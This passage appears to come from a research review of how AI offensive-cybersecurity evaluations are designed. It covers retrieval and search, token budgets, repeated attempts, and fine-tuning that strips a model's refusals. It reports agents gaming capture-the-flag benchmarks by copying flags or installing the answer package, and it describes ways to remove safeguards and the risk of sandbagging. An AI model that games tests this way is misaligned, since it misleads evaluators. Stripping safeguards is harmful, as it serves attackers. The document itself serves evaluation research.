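General references are the easiest information for attackers to get. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete ablation of them in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. They first tested models' existing knowledge with questions drawn from 1,084 public write-ups of how people solved past challenges. GPT-4 Turbo answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 52% of the open-ended ones. It could identify most of the techniques but often failed to recall the right one for a given situation.

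They built an agent, CTFAgent, to fix this by retrieving relevant passages. When the model reads a program's code, a search finds lessons from write-ups about similar code. When the model proposes an attack, a second search finds advice on carrying it out. CTFAgent also has an interactive environment with a better decompiler, hints on using the tools, and a connection that lets the model exchange messages with a server line by line.

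Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo on 100 challenges from InterCode and 200 harder ones from the NYU CTF dataset:

| Version | InterCode: right approach found | InterCode: fully solved | NYU: fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CTFAgent | 82 | 73 | 18 |
| Without retrieval | 76 | 59 | 13 |
| Without interactive environment | 69 | 61 | 8 |
| Earlier framework with neither | 48 | 39 | 8 |

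Without retrieval, the agent fully solved 14 fewer InterCode challenges, but it missed the right approach in only six more. The retrieved references seem to have helped more with carrying out an attack than with choosing one. Removing the interactive environment lowered the full-solve rate slightly less than removing retrieval did, from 73% to 61%.

On InterCode, retrieval and the environment partly substitute for each other. Compared with the earlier framework, retrieval alone added 22 solved challenges and the environment alone added 20, but together they added only 34. On the harder NYU challenges, they look complementary. Retrieval alone added nothing, the environment alone added five, and together they added ten. An evaluator who tested retrieval on the NYU challenges with only the basic command line would have concluded that the write-ups were useless.

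The NYU differences are small, and Ji and colleagues ran each challenge only once. The earlier frameworks may also differ from CTFAgent in other ways. But the 14-point loss on InterCode is large enough to take seriously. The write-ups used for retrieval are free, though an attacker would still have to build the retrieval system, since the researchers restricted access to theirs.

Isozaki and colleagues designed a similar ablation with HackTricks, a public guide to attack techniques. They started with PentestGPT, an assistant that tells a human operator what to try next, running on Llama 3.1 405B. They then added a running summary, a structured to-do list and finally passages from HackTricks, keeping the earlier additions at each step. Because the guide came last, the experiment measures only what it adds for an agent that already has the summary and to-do list. The experiment also used only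 two practice machines, which are too few to tell how far a gain would carry over to other targets.

### Knowledge of a particular target

None of these experiments varies what the model knows about a particular organisation, such as who works there or how its network is arranged. Isozaki and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much work such knowledge could save. They divided attacks on 13 practice machines into 152 tasks, 72 of which were reconnaissance (finding out what the machine runs and where it might be weak). GPT-4o completed 29 of the 72, and Llama 3.1 405B completed 32.

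An insider, or a group that had already studied the target, could skip much of this work. That would have removed nearly half the tasks, most of which these older models failed. Newer models probably fail fewer of them, but an attacker who already has the answers would still save time and avoid scans that might alert a defender.

The researchers also gave the assistant knowledge that an attacker would lack. Whenever it failed a task, they supplied the correct commands and the expected result so that they could test the next task. This is a sensible way to find a model's weaknesses, but the later scores depend on help from someone who already knows the solution. Neither model gained full control of any machine without failing at some step.

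### How information can inflate a score

Giving the model source code is one way a benchmark can inflate scores. CyberGym supplies the code at every level, which is realistic for open-source programs because attackers can download it too, but would not be for software that a company wrote for itself. Benchmarks contain few such programs, since researchers usually cannot obtain closed software to recreate its flaws. Fang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both tested mainly open-source software, so their scores are weak evidence about private software, whether or not they gave the model the code.

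Evaluators also hint at weaknesses. CVE-Bench tells the agent that the application is vulnerable and lists eight kinds of attack that count as success. A real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw. Capture-the-flag tasks go further, because their designers plant a flaw for players to find. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes a task in which the program contained a routine whose only purpose was to print the hidden string. At Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the models a similar advantage by accident.

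Search can inflate scores the most, since the agent can find the answer online. Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, an existing agent, and tested it with three models on 180 NYU challenges. The average success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, which is 62 more challenges solved across the three models. They found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. In 63 of these the agent copied the hidden string from an outside source, and in eight it used a published write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers.

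There were thus enough attempts to account for the whole gain, though the agents might have solved some of those challenges anyway. Not all the searching was cheating. Human competitors also start by looking up techniques, and in one case the agent found general guides to the relevant kind of flaw and then worked out the attack itself. Banning search would remove this help along with the answers.

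Models can also remember solutions from training. When Lee and colleagues told two models to rely only on their own reasoning, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This does not prove that the models had been recalling answers, because the instruction also barred "any pre-trained knowledge", which could include ordinary expertise. New challenges avoid the problem, and in five live competitions the agents solved 6.3% of them, compared with 14.4% of the old NYU challenges. Some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty, which the researchers could measure only roughly.

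### Separating attacks from looked-up answers

A trace study published in August 2026 suggests that looked-up answers are less common when the evaluator does not add a search tool. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the full record of 1,435 attempts by six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 capture-the-flag challenges. Two language models labelled each step, and security researchers checked a sample and the unclear cases. The agents recovered the hidden string, or flag, 1,056 times:

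| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the answer by reasoning, with no visible attack | 10.9% |
| Neither an attack nor a derivation supports the answer | 16.2% |

In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed in the test environment, where the agent could read it without an attack. Only 17 involved recall or an outside source. In one of those 17, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it searched the competition organisers' public code repository and found a write-up containing the flag. The write-up also explained the intended attack, which the model never carried out.

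Milner and colleagues also rescored the models, counting only flags that came from an executed attack. Every model lost between 17.4% and 22.6% of its score. This count is too strict because it also removes answers that a model properly worked out, for instance by solving a cryptographic puzzle in its reasoning. The 16.2% without support is a better estimate of the inflation. That share ranged from 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench, so no single adjustment would correct every score.

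An evaluator who wants to keep search enabled can use new challenges or check the logs for copied answers. The evaluator can also replace the live internet with a saved collection of general references, which must not contain solutions to the test tasks. CTFAgent stores lessons from write-ups rather than the full text, but the lessons can include sample attack inputs, so an evaluator would still have to check them for overlap with the test tasks.

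A published exploit for a flaw that the target hasn't patched may be all a real attacker needs, whereas a copied flag is of no use to them. A model that finds such an exploit, adapts it and runs it successfully has shown a real capability, so excluding every published solution would understate what the model can do against old, unpatched software. The trace study's distinction is useful here because it depends on whether the model attacked the target, not on where it learned the method.

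### The same task for two attackers

Suppose a model triggers 20% of the flaws in CyberGym at level 1. That figure probably overstates how well the model would do for a criminal group trying to break into software that a company wrote for itself. The group has neither the source code nor a description of any flaw, and it cannot run a copy of the program to test its guesses. Even if the model did find a flaw, it would have triggered only a crash, which the group would still have to turn into a working attack.

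A state team wants to attack a widely used open-source program that its target has been slow to update. The team has the patch, and an insider has told it exactly which version the target runs. It may also have unpublished notes on how to trigger the flaw. The same 20% could well understate the team's chances, because the evaluator withheld information that the team would use.

The evaluator could test the model on the same flaws at level 0, for an attacker who has only the code, and at level 3, for one who has the patch. Averaging the two cases would describe neither attacker. To represent the criminals, who lack even the code, the evaluator would need a further test that provides only the running program. If a model did nearly as well at level 0 as at level 3, keeping the details of a flaw secret would give defenders little protection against anyone with the code. If it did much better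 at level 3, the time between a patch's release and its installation would be especially dangerous.

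## Experiments that vary tokens, time and number of attempts

An attacker who has no map of the target's network can still let the model work longer, or restart it when it fails. This costs some money but takes very little skill. Evaluators often limit models to a few million tokens per attempt, and experiments from 2026 show that tests with such limits can miss much of what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

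### What longer runs add

Small token budgets used to affect test results less. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below their token caps. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, earlier models tended to lose track of their work and struggled to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added cost without improving results.

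AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. A run that long contains more text than a model can read at once, so AISI's scaffold included a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier part of the run.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. With the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so the improvement probably comes at least partly from the models themselves. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

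Larger token budgets also improve results on long attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 59% on AISI's cyber ranges when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

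According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and was still making progress at 100 million tokens. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. If AISI had set a cap of 10 million tokens, it would probably have recorded no completions for either version.

### Equal gains for each doubling

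AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

success = a + b log₂(budget)

Here b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds, and a is the success rate at a budget of one unit, such as a million tokens. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The second budget is 25 times the first, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points.

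Each additional gain of the same size takes more tokens. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens per attempt adds 5.4 points, and so does going from 50 to 100 million. The formula holds only over a limited range. In this example, it gives a success rate slightly below zero at 1 million tokens and doesn't reach 100% until about 400 billion tokens.

A single task may not follow this line. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one with the time a skilled person needs. When a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though this varies a lot. A model may therefore have almost no chance at a long task below a certain token budget and a good chance above it. Averaging over tasks of many lengths turns these jumps into a smooth curve, because each increase in the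 budget lets the model solve a few more tasks.

A fixed cap thus cuts off the longest tasks first. Those are often the ones that most resemble a complete attack.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. Evaluators estimate this human time for every task, run the model on each one, fit a curve of success against length, and find where the curve crosses the chosen probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

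AISI later found that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Defenders who planned around the slower trend would overestimate how long they have to prepare.

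The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI chose the 2.5-million-token cap partly because the newest models otherwise succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. The later estimate comes from a fitted curve that probably extends past the length of the longest task. It is good evidence that the small cap hides much of what models can do, but weak evidence about how a model would do on a 14-hour task.

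A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also found a large effect. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Rerunning the model's failures with 10 million tokens raised the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. But the rerun also gave the model a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, so the larger token budget may account for only part of the increase.

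### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, twenty attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A model that looks unreliable in a test could therefore succeed more often than not for an attacker who can try twenty times.

Real attempts are not independent, because they share the same model, tools and target. A misunderstanding that ruins the first attempt may well ruin the second. An average success rate of 5% could also come from a model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, and twenty attempts at each task would still solve only 5% of them. If half the tasks were impossible for the model and it had a 10% chance at each of the rest, the average would again be 5%, but twenty attempts at each task would solve about 44%.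 To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to run each task many times and count how many tasks the model solves at least once.

On a live network, a failed attempt can also make the next one harder. A defender who notices it may change a stolen password, patch the flaw or disconnect the machine. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says assessments probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

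How often an attacker can retry depends on the target and on the stage of the attack. Criminals with many possible victims can try another after each failure, while a spy agency that wants one ministry's files may get only one chance. But even the spy agency can retry freely while it looks for flaws in software it has downloaded.

Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when a login has worked, but a novice with twenty laboratory protocols, only one of them sound, may not know which to use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such feedback helps outside security. They let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models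 learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not.

Even the 9.3 points may be too generous for a novice, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks.

### One long run or several short ones

An attacker with a fixed supply of tokens has to decide how to divide it among attempts. In AISI's illustration, 50 million tokens are enough for either one attempt with a 30% chance of success or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens, each with a 5% chance. If the short attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But if the task cannot be done in 2 million tokens, all 25 will fail.

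McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget. A task counts as solved here if any of the runs solved it:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
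| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

For HealthBench, which has no right or wrong answers, "solved" means a score above the median. Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks that consist only of questions. On the other three, where the model works with tools, ten runs did better than one only near the largest budgets, and three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. The experiment did not include cyber tasks, but hacking is more like the tool-based benchmarks, so very short attempts would probably waste much of an attacker's budget.

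A few medium-length sessions may work better than one long session or many short ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied agents on open-ended programming and research problems, again outside security. They compared continuing a run with starting afresh. The comparison relied on the fact that the best of ten independent attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating a single further attempt. At first the agents improved faster than fresh starts would have, but later more slowly. On a packing puzzle with a total of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones.

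Several short runs can also finish sooner than one long run, because they can work at the same time. Judging by the median time and token use of the newer Astra model at Zero Energy, one run of 100 million tokens would take about 21 hours, while ten simultaneous runs of 10 million tokens each would take about two hours. The difference matters to attackers who have to act before the target installs a patch, and to outside evaluators, who often get less than a week with a model.

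### What a success costs

The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 30% succeed, each success costs about $33. AISI credits Irregular with proposing this measure and expects it to fall and then rise as the budget grows. Very short runs rarely succeed, so each success is expensive. In very long runs, much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone irreparably wrong. AISI suggests finding the budget that minimizes the cost per success.

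That budget can be too small for a safety test. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran DeepSeek V4 Flash three times on each of the 39 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. With spending capped at $0.80 per attempt, it succeeded in 76% of attempts for a total of $30.43, or about $0.34 per success. With a cap of $2.10, it succeeded in 86% for $48.88, or about $0.48 per success. (The paper gives figures about three times as high, apparently because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of tasks solved in one.)

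The lower cap is more efficient, but an evaluator who stopped there would miss about a dozen successes that cost around $1.50 each, an amount most attackers would pay for a working attack.

AISI's runs also cost little by most attackers' standards. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. RAND's amateur attacker, with a budget of up to $1,000, could pay for around a hundred runs at the average cost. A run of 100 million tokens on one of the cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

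But a low cost per run does not guarantee a low cost per successful attack. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11. The amateur could afford more than 800 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro and still not complete the attack once.

Newer models can also do the same work for less money. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware and found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less at equal prices per token.

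### Where extra tokens add little

On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the smaller budget. AISI argues this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

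If this is right, larger budgets should help more with biological design software, which returns errors that an agent can correct, than with written advice about laboratory work. But this is still a guess, because none of the seven benchmarks in the study measures biological or chemical misuse.

The gain from extra tokens also depends on the starting budget. Going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. Gains were small on two benchmarks that already had generous budgets. Extending SWE-Bench Pro from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points, and extending TerminalBench from 7.3 to 10 million added 1.3.

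Kassianik and colleagues report that agents' performance on defensive security work plateaus as spending increases. Their benchmark asks agents 31 questions about a company's security logs after simulated attacks. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They conclude that this work depends more on choosing the right searches than on spending more.

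The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. A separate limit of 250 messages also affected 14 of the 93 attempts at the higher cap. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the same questions when it could spend more than $0.80, so some of the apparent plateau may come from the model tested or from the message limit.

### Telling a weak model from a starved test

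A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the evaluator stopped it too early. The score's slope at the end of the budget helps to separate the two. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The measure is the number of points that a tenfold increase in the token budget would add at the current rate. Anything below 1 point counts as a plateau. In AISI's illustration, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling is about 18 points per tenfold increase, so the model is far from its limit. On AISI's real capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens.

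How the failed runs ended also helps show whether more tokens would have helped. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up all their tokens, so a larger budget might have changed the result. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. A model that repeats itself with millions of tokens left probably needs a better tool or a new idea.

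However, a flat curve does not prove that a model is weak. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be stuck at a low level while Mythos Preview completed most of the steps. A plateau can also come from the scaffold, or from a limit on turns or time that the evaluator has overlooked. An evaluator would also have to relax those limits and try another scaffold before attributing the plateau to the model.

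AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve levels off as the budget grows. Below such a budget, failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. The minimum will probably rise over time, since newer models make better use of long runs, and measuring it for each model will be expensive. AISI is therefore also trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

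A curve of success against budget also lets readers look up the result for a particular attacker, from a novice with a few dollars at the left end to a state team at the right, but only if evaluators publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 model reports, papers and leaderboards for their five main benchmarks, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

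## Experiments that fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards

Even with plenty of tokens, a model can score zero because it refuses the task, so treating refusal as inability would rank some of the strongest models among the most harmless. *CyberDualEval* (2026) asked ten models to demonstrate and exploit software flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused every such request, while none of the three open-weight models refused more than ten requests. One of the five, GPT-6 Astra, took over AISI's hardened network when its safeguards were off.

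*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures ability and willingness separately and multiplies them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Suppose a model answers 60% of hazardous biology questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two rates gives an effective capability of 3%, which rises to 60% if someone removes the refusals. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different sets of questions, and the model may refuse most often on the questions it could answer best.

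### Three changes and who can make them

Evaluators who test a model with "safeguards off" may be using a version that doesn't refuse, or may have switched off the external filters that check requests and answers. Some also train the model to do the dangerous task better. Removing refusals or filters exposes ability the model already has, while training can add to it.

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals of cybersecurity requests apparently came from the model itself, so an evaluator who switched off only the filters would have measured mostly refusals.

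| Change | Ordinary user of a hosted model | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Someone holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | Can only try to talk the model out of them | Possible if the training gets past the provider's checks | Yes, or can download a version that someone else has modified |
| Switch off external filters | No | No, the provider still runs them | Yes, the filters are separate from the weights |
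| Train for the dangerous task | No | Within the provider's limits | Yes, as far as data, skill and computing allow |

*Trojan-Speak* (2026) points out that fine-tuning services let customers use frontier capabilities without running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters themselves. But the provider can inspect the training data and close the account.

Attackers can download open-weight models that others have already altered to stop them refusing requests. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered this way with one popular technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count is evidence that such models are easy to get, but it doesn't measure how much harm they could do because it doesn't separate strong models from weak ones.

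### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

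The researchers first made a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology questions and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had a command line, security software and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

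They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats.

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
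|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; about 0% before, because it refused |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |

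On four further biology tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. An attacker could therefore probably get much of that improvement without a seven-figure budget by downloading a modified model and connecting it to a search tool.

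The hacking results changed much less. The original model never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Every model scored 0% on the five cyber ranges unless it received hints. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%.

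The other methods the researchers tried for improving the model's hacking, such as training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts is practical only where an attacker can retry unnoticed.

Wallace and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of misuse, but their hacking scores probably underestimate it. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches. Deng and colleagues reduced such failures with better scaffolds, but Wallace and colleagues used simple ones. They also acknowledge that their training dataset was small and contained no real-world zero-days. Even thorough training gives an upper bound only if the model does not deliberately underperform.

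### The release decision and its reviewers

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field even with the training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also argued that the release would add little danger, because on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

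The comparison erred on the side of caution by overstating gpt-oss's lead over other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. They acknowledge that comparing each release with existing models has a weakness, because a series of slightly better releases could eventually reach the "High" threshold without any one of them looking like a large step.

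No outside group repeated the experiment before the release. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead because the training took so many resources. One reviewer, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR counted eight, including only two of the six that asked for additional evaluations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days.

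In response to the review, OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had inflated scores and added the training data on faulty protocols. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, so a model's rating might depend largely on ProtocolQA, the one where experts still did better. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them with METR. Readers can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from "High".

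METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

### What $36 of computing can add

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) assumed a much poorer attacker, with eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. They also ruled out help from stronger models or outside information, so the agent could learn only from its own attempts. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, and tested it mainly on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students.

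| Way of improving the agent | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Allowed up to ten per task | Large gain, with diminishing returns |
| Longer attempts | Raised the limit from 10 to 30 rounds | Large gain, though the agent sometimes kept repeating a command |
| Better prompts | Had the model revise the task prompt after each failure | Largest gain within the budget |
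| Self-training | Trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts | Better than the original on new tasks, but longer training made its attempts less varied |
| Better workflow | Had the model redesign its own scaffold | Higher success on single attempts, but with noisy results |

The original agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single attempt. Wei and colleagues report that the best method improved on this by more than 40%. If that is a relative gain, the improved agent solved at least 81% of the tasks, about eight more than the original.

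Little of this is evidence about fine-tuning. Only one of the five methods, self-training, changes the weights, and someone using a hosted model could try the other four if its safeguards allowed it. The best result came from repeated attempts with revised prompts, while the 58% baseline allowed only one attempt. Some of the gain therefore comes from retrying, although revising the prompts did better than retrying alone.

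According to Wei and colleagues, the improvements that use the least computing mostly require a target that the attacker can reset, such as a downloaded program. If the target is a login page that locks after several failures, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks. Doing so through self-training or workflow redesign uses more computing because each candidate version needs testing.

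The benchmark was easy and the model is now old, so the 40% figure should not be applied to current systems. The experiment still shows that an unmodified agent can score far below what someone with very little money could achieve by modifying it. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped.

### Which attackers these budgets match

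RAND's amateur has a budget of up to $1,000, enough to pay for Wei and colleagues' computing more than 27 times over, but might not know how to train a model or redesign a scaffold. The experiment therefore represents a technically skilled attacker with little money better than it represents a novice.

The attacker in OpenAI's test would spend at least as much on computing alone as RAND's crime syndicate could spend on a whole operation. That budget is closer to that of a leading state institution, which has up to $10 million. OpenAI also used its own training system, which most attackers could not match, so the model was trained better than criminals could train it. But a state team might get better results by adding private data and a stronger scaffold.

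When a model's weights are open, even the poorest attackers can use versions that others have paid to modify. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the new weights, perhaps without realising that it has made the model more dangerous. OpenAI's threat model excluded actors with more resources than its assumed attacker, and METR says this case was out of scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but they need much less skill if someone else has already published a modified version.

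### When a test needs fine-tuning

A test without fine-tuning can be realistic for a closed service whose users can't train the model. It should measure what the model does with its safeguards on and how easily users can get around them. The company can also watch for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned their accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If a service offers fine-tuning, the model should also be tested after whatever training customers can get past the provider's checks.

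Testing an open-weight model without fine-tuning it can badly understate what attackers could do with it. The unmodified gpt-oss scored about 0% on the long questions about biological threats, while the modified version beat the expert baseline. GovAI argues that filtering dangerous material from the training data slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, since they can retrain an open model on public data. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a test that Princeton researchers built to measure this in specialised biological models.

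*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work that compared two ways to keep a model from learning hazardous biology through fine-tuning. Filtering the training data made the model over ten times as resistant as adding safeguards after the initial training. OpenAI tried a milder measure for gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets, but found no clear benefit. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction.

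The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release, because standard tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. The Singapore document also says such assessments must consider malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

Some prominent tests still leave out fine-tuning. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports no fine-tuning. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the strongest closed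 models did on 20 of the flaws on average.

The evaluators had disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably explain little of the gap. But Kimi K3's score could still understate what a state team could achieve by training the weights on its own collection of exploits. OpenAI's small gains from cyber training are only weak evidence against this, because they came from training an older model on capture-the-flag challenges.

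## Trials in which people use the models

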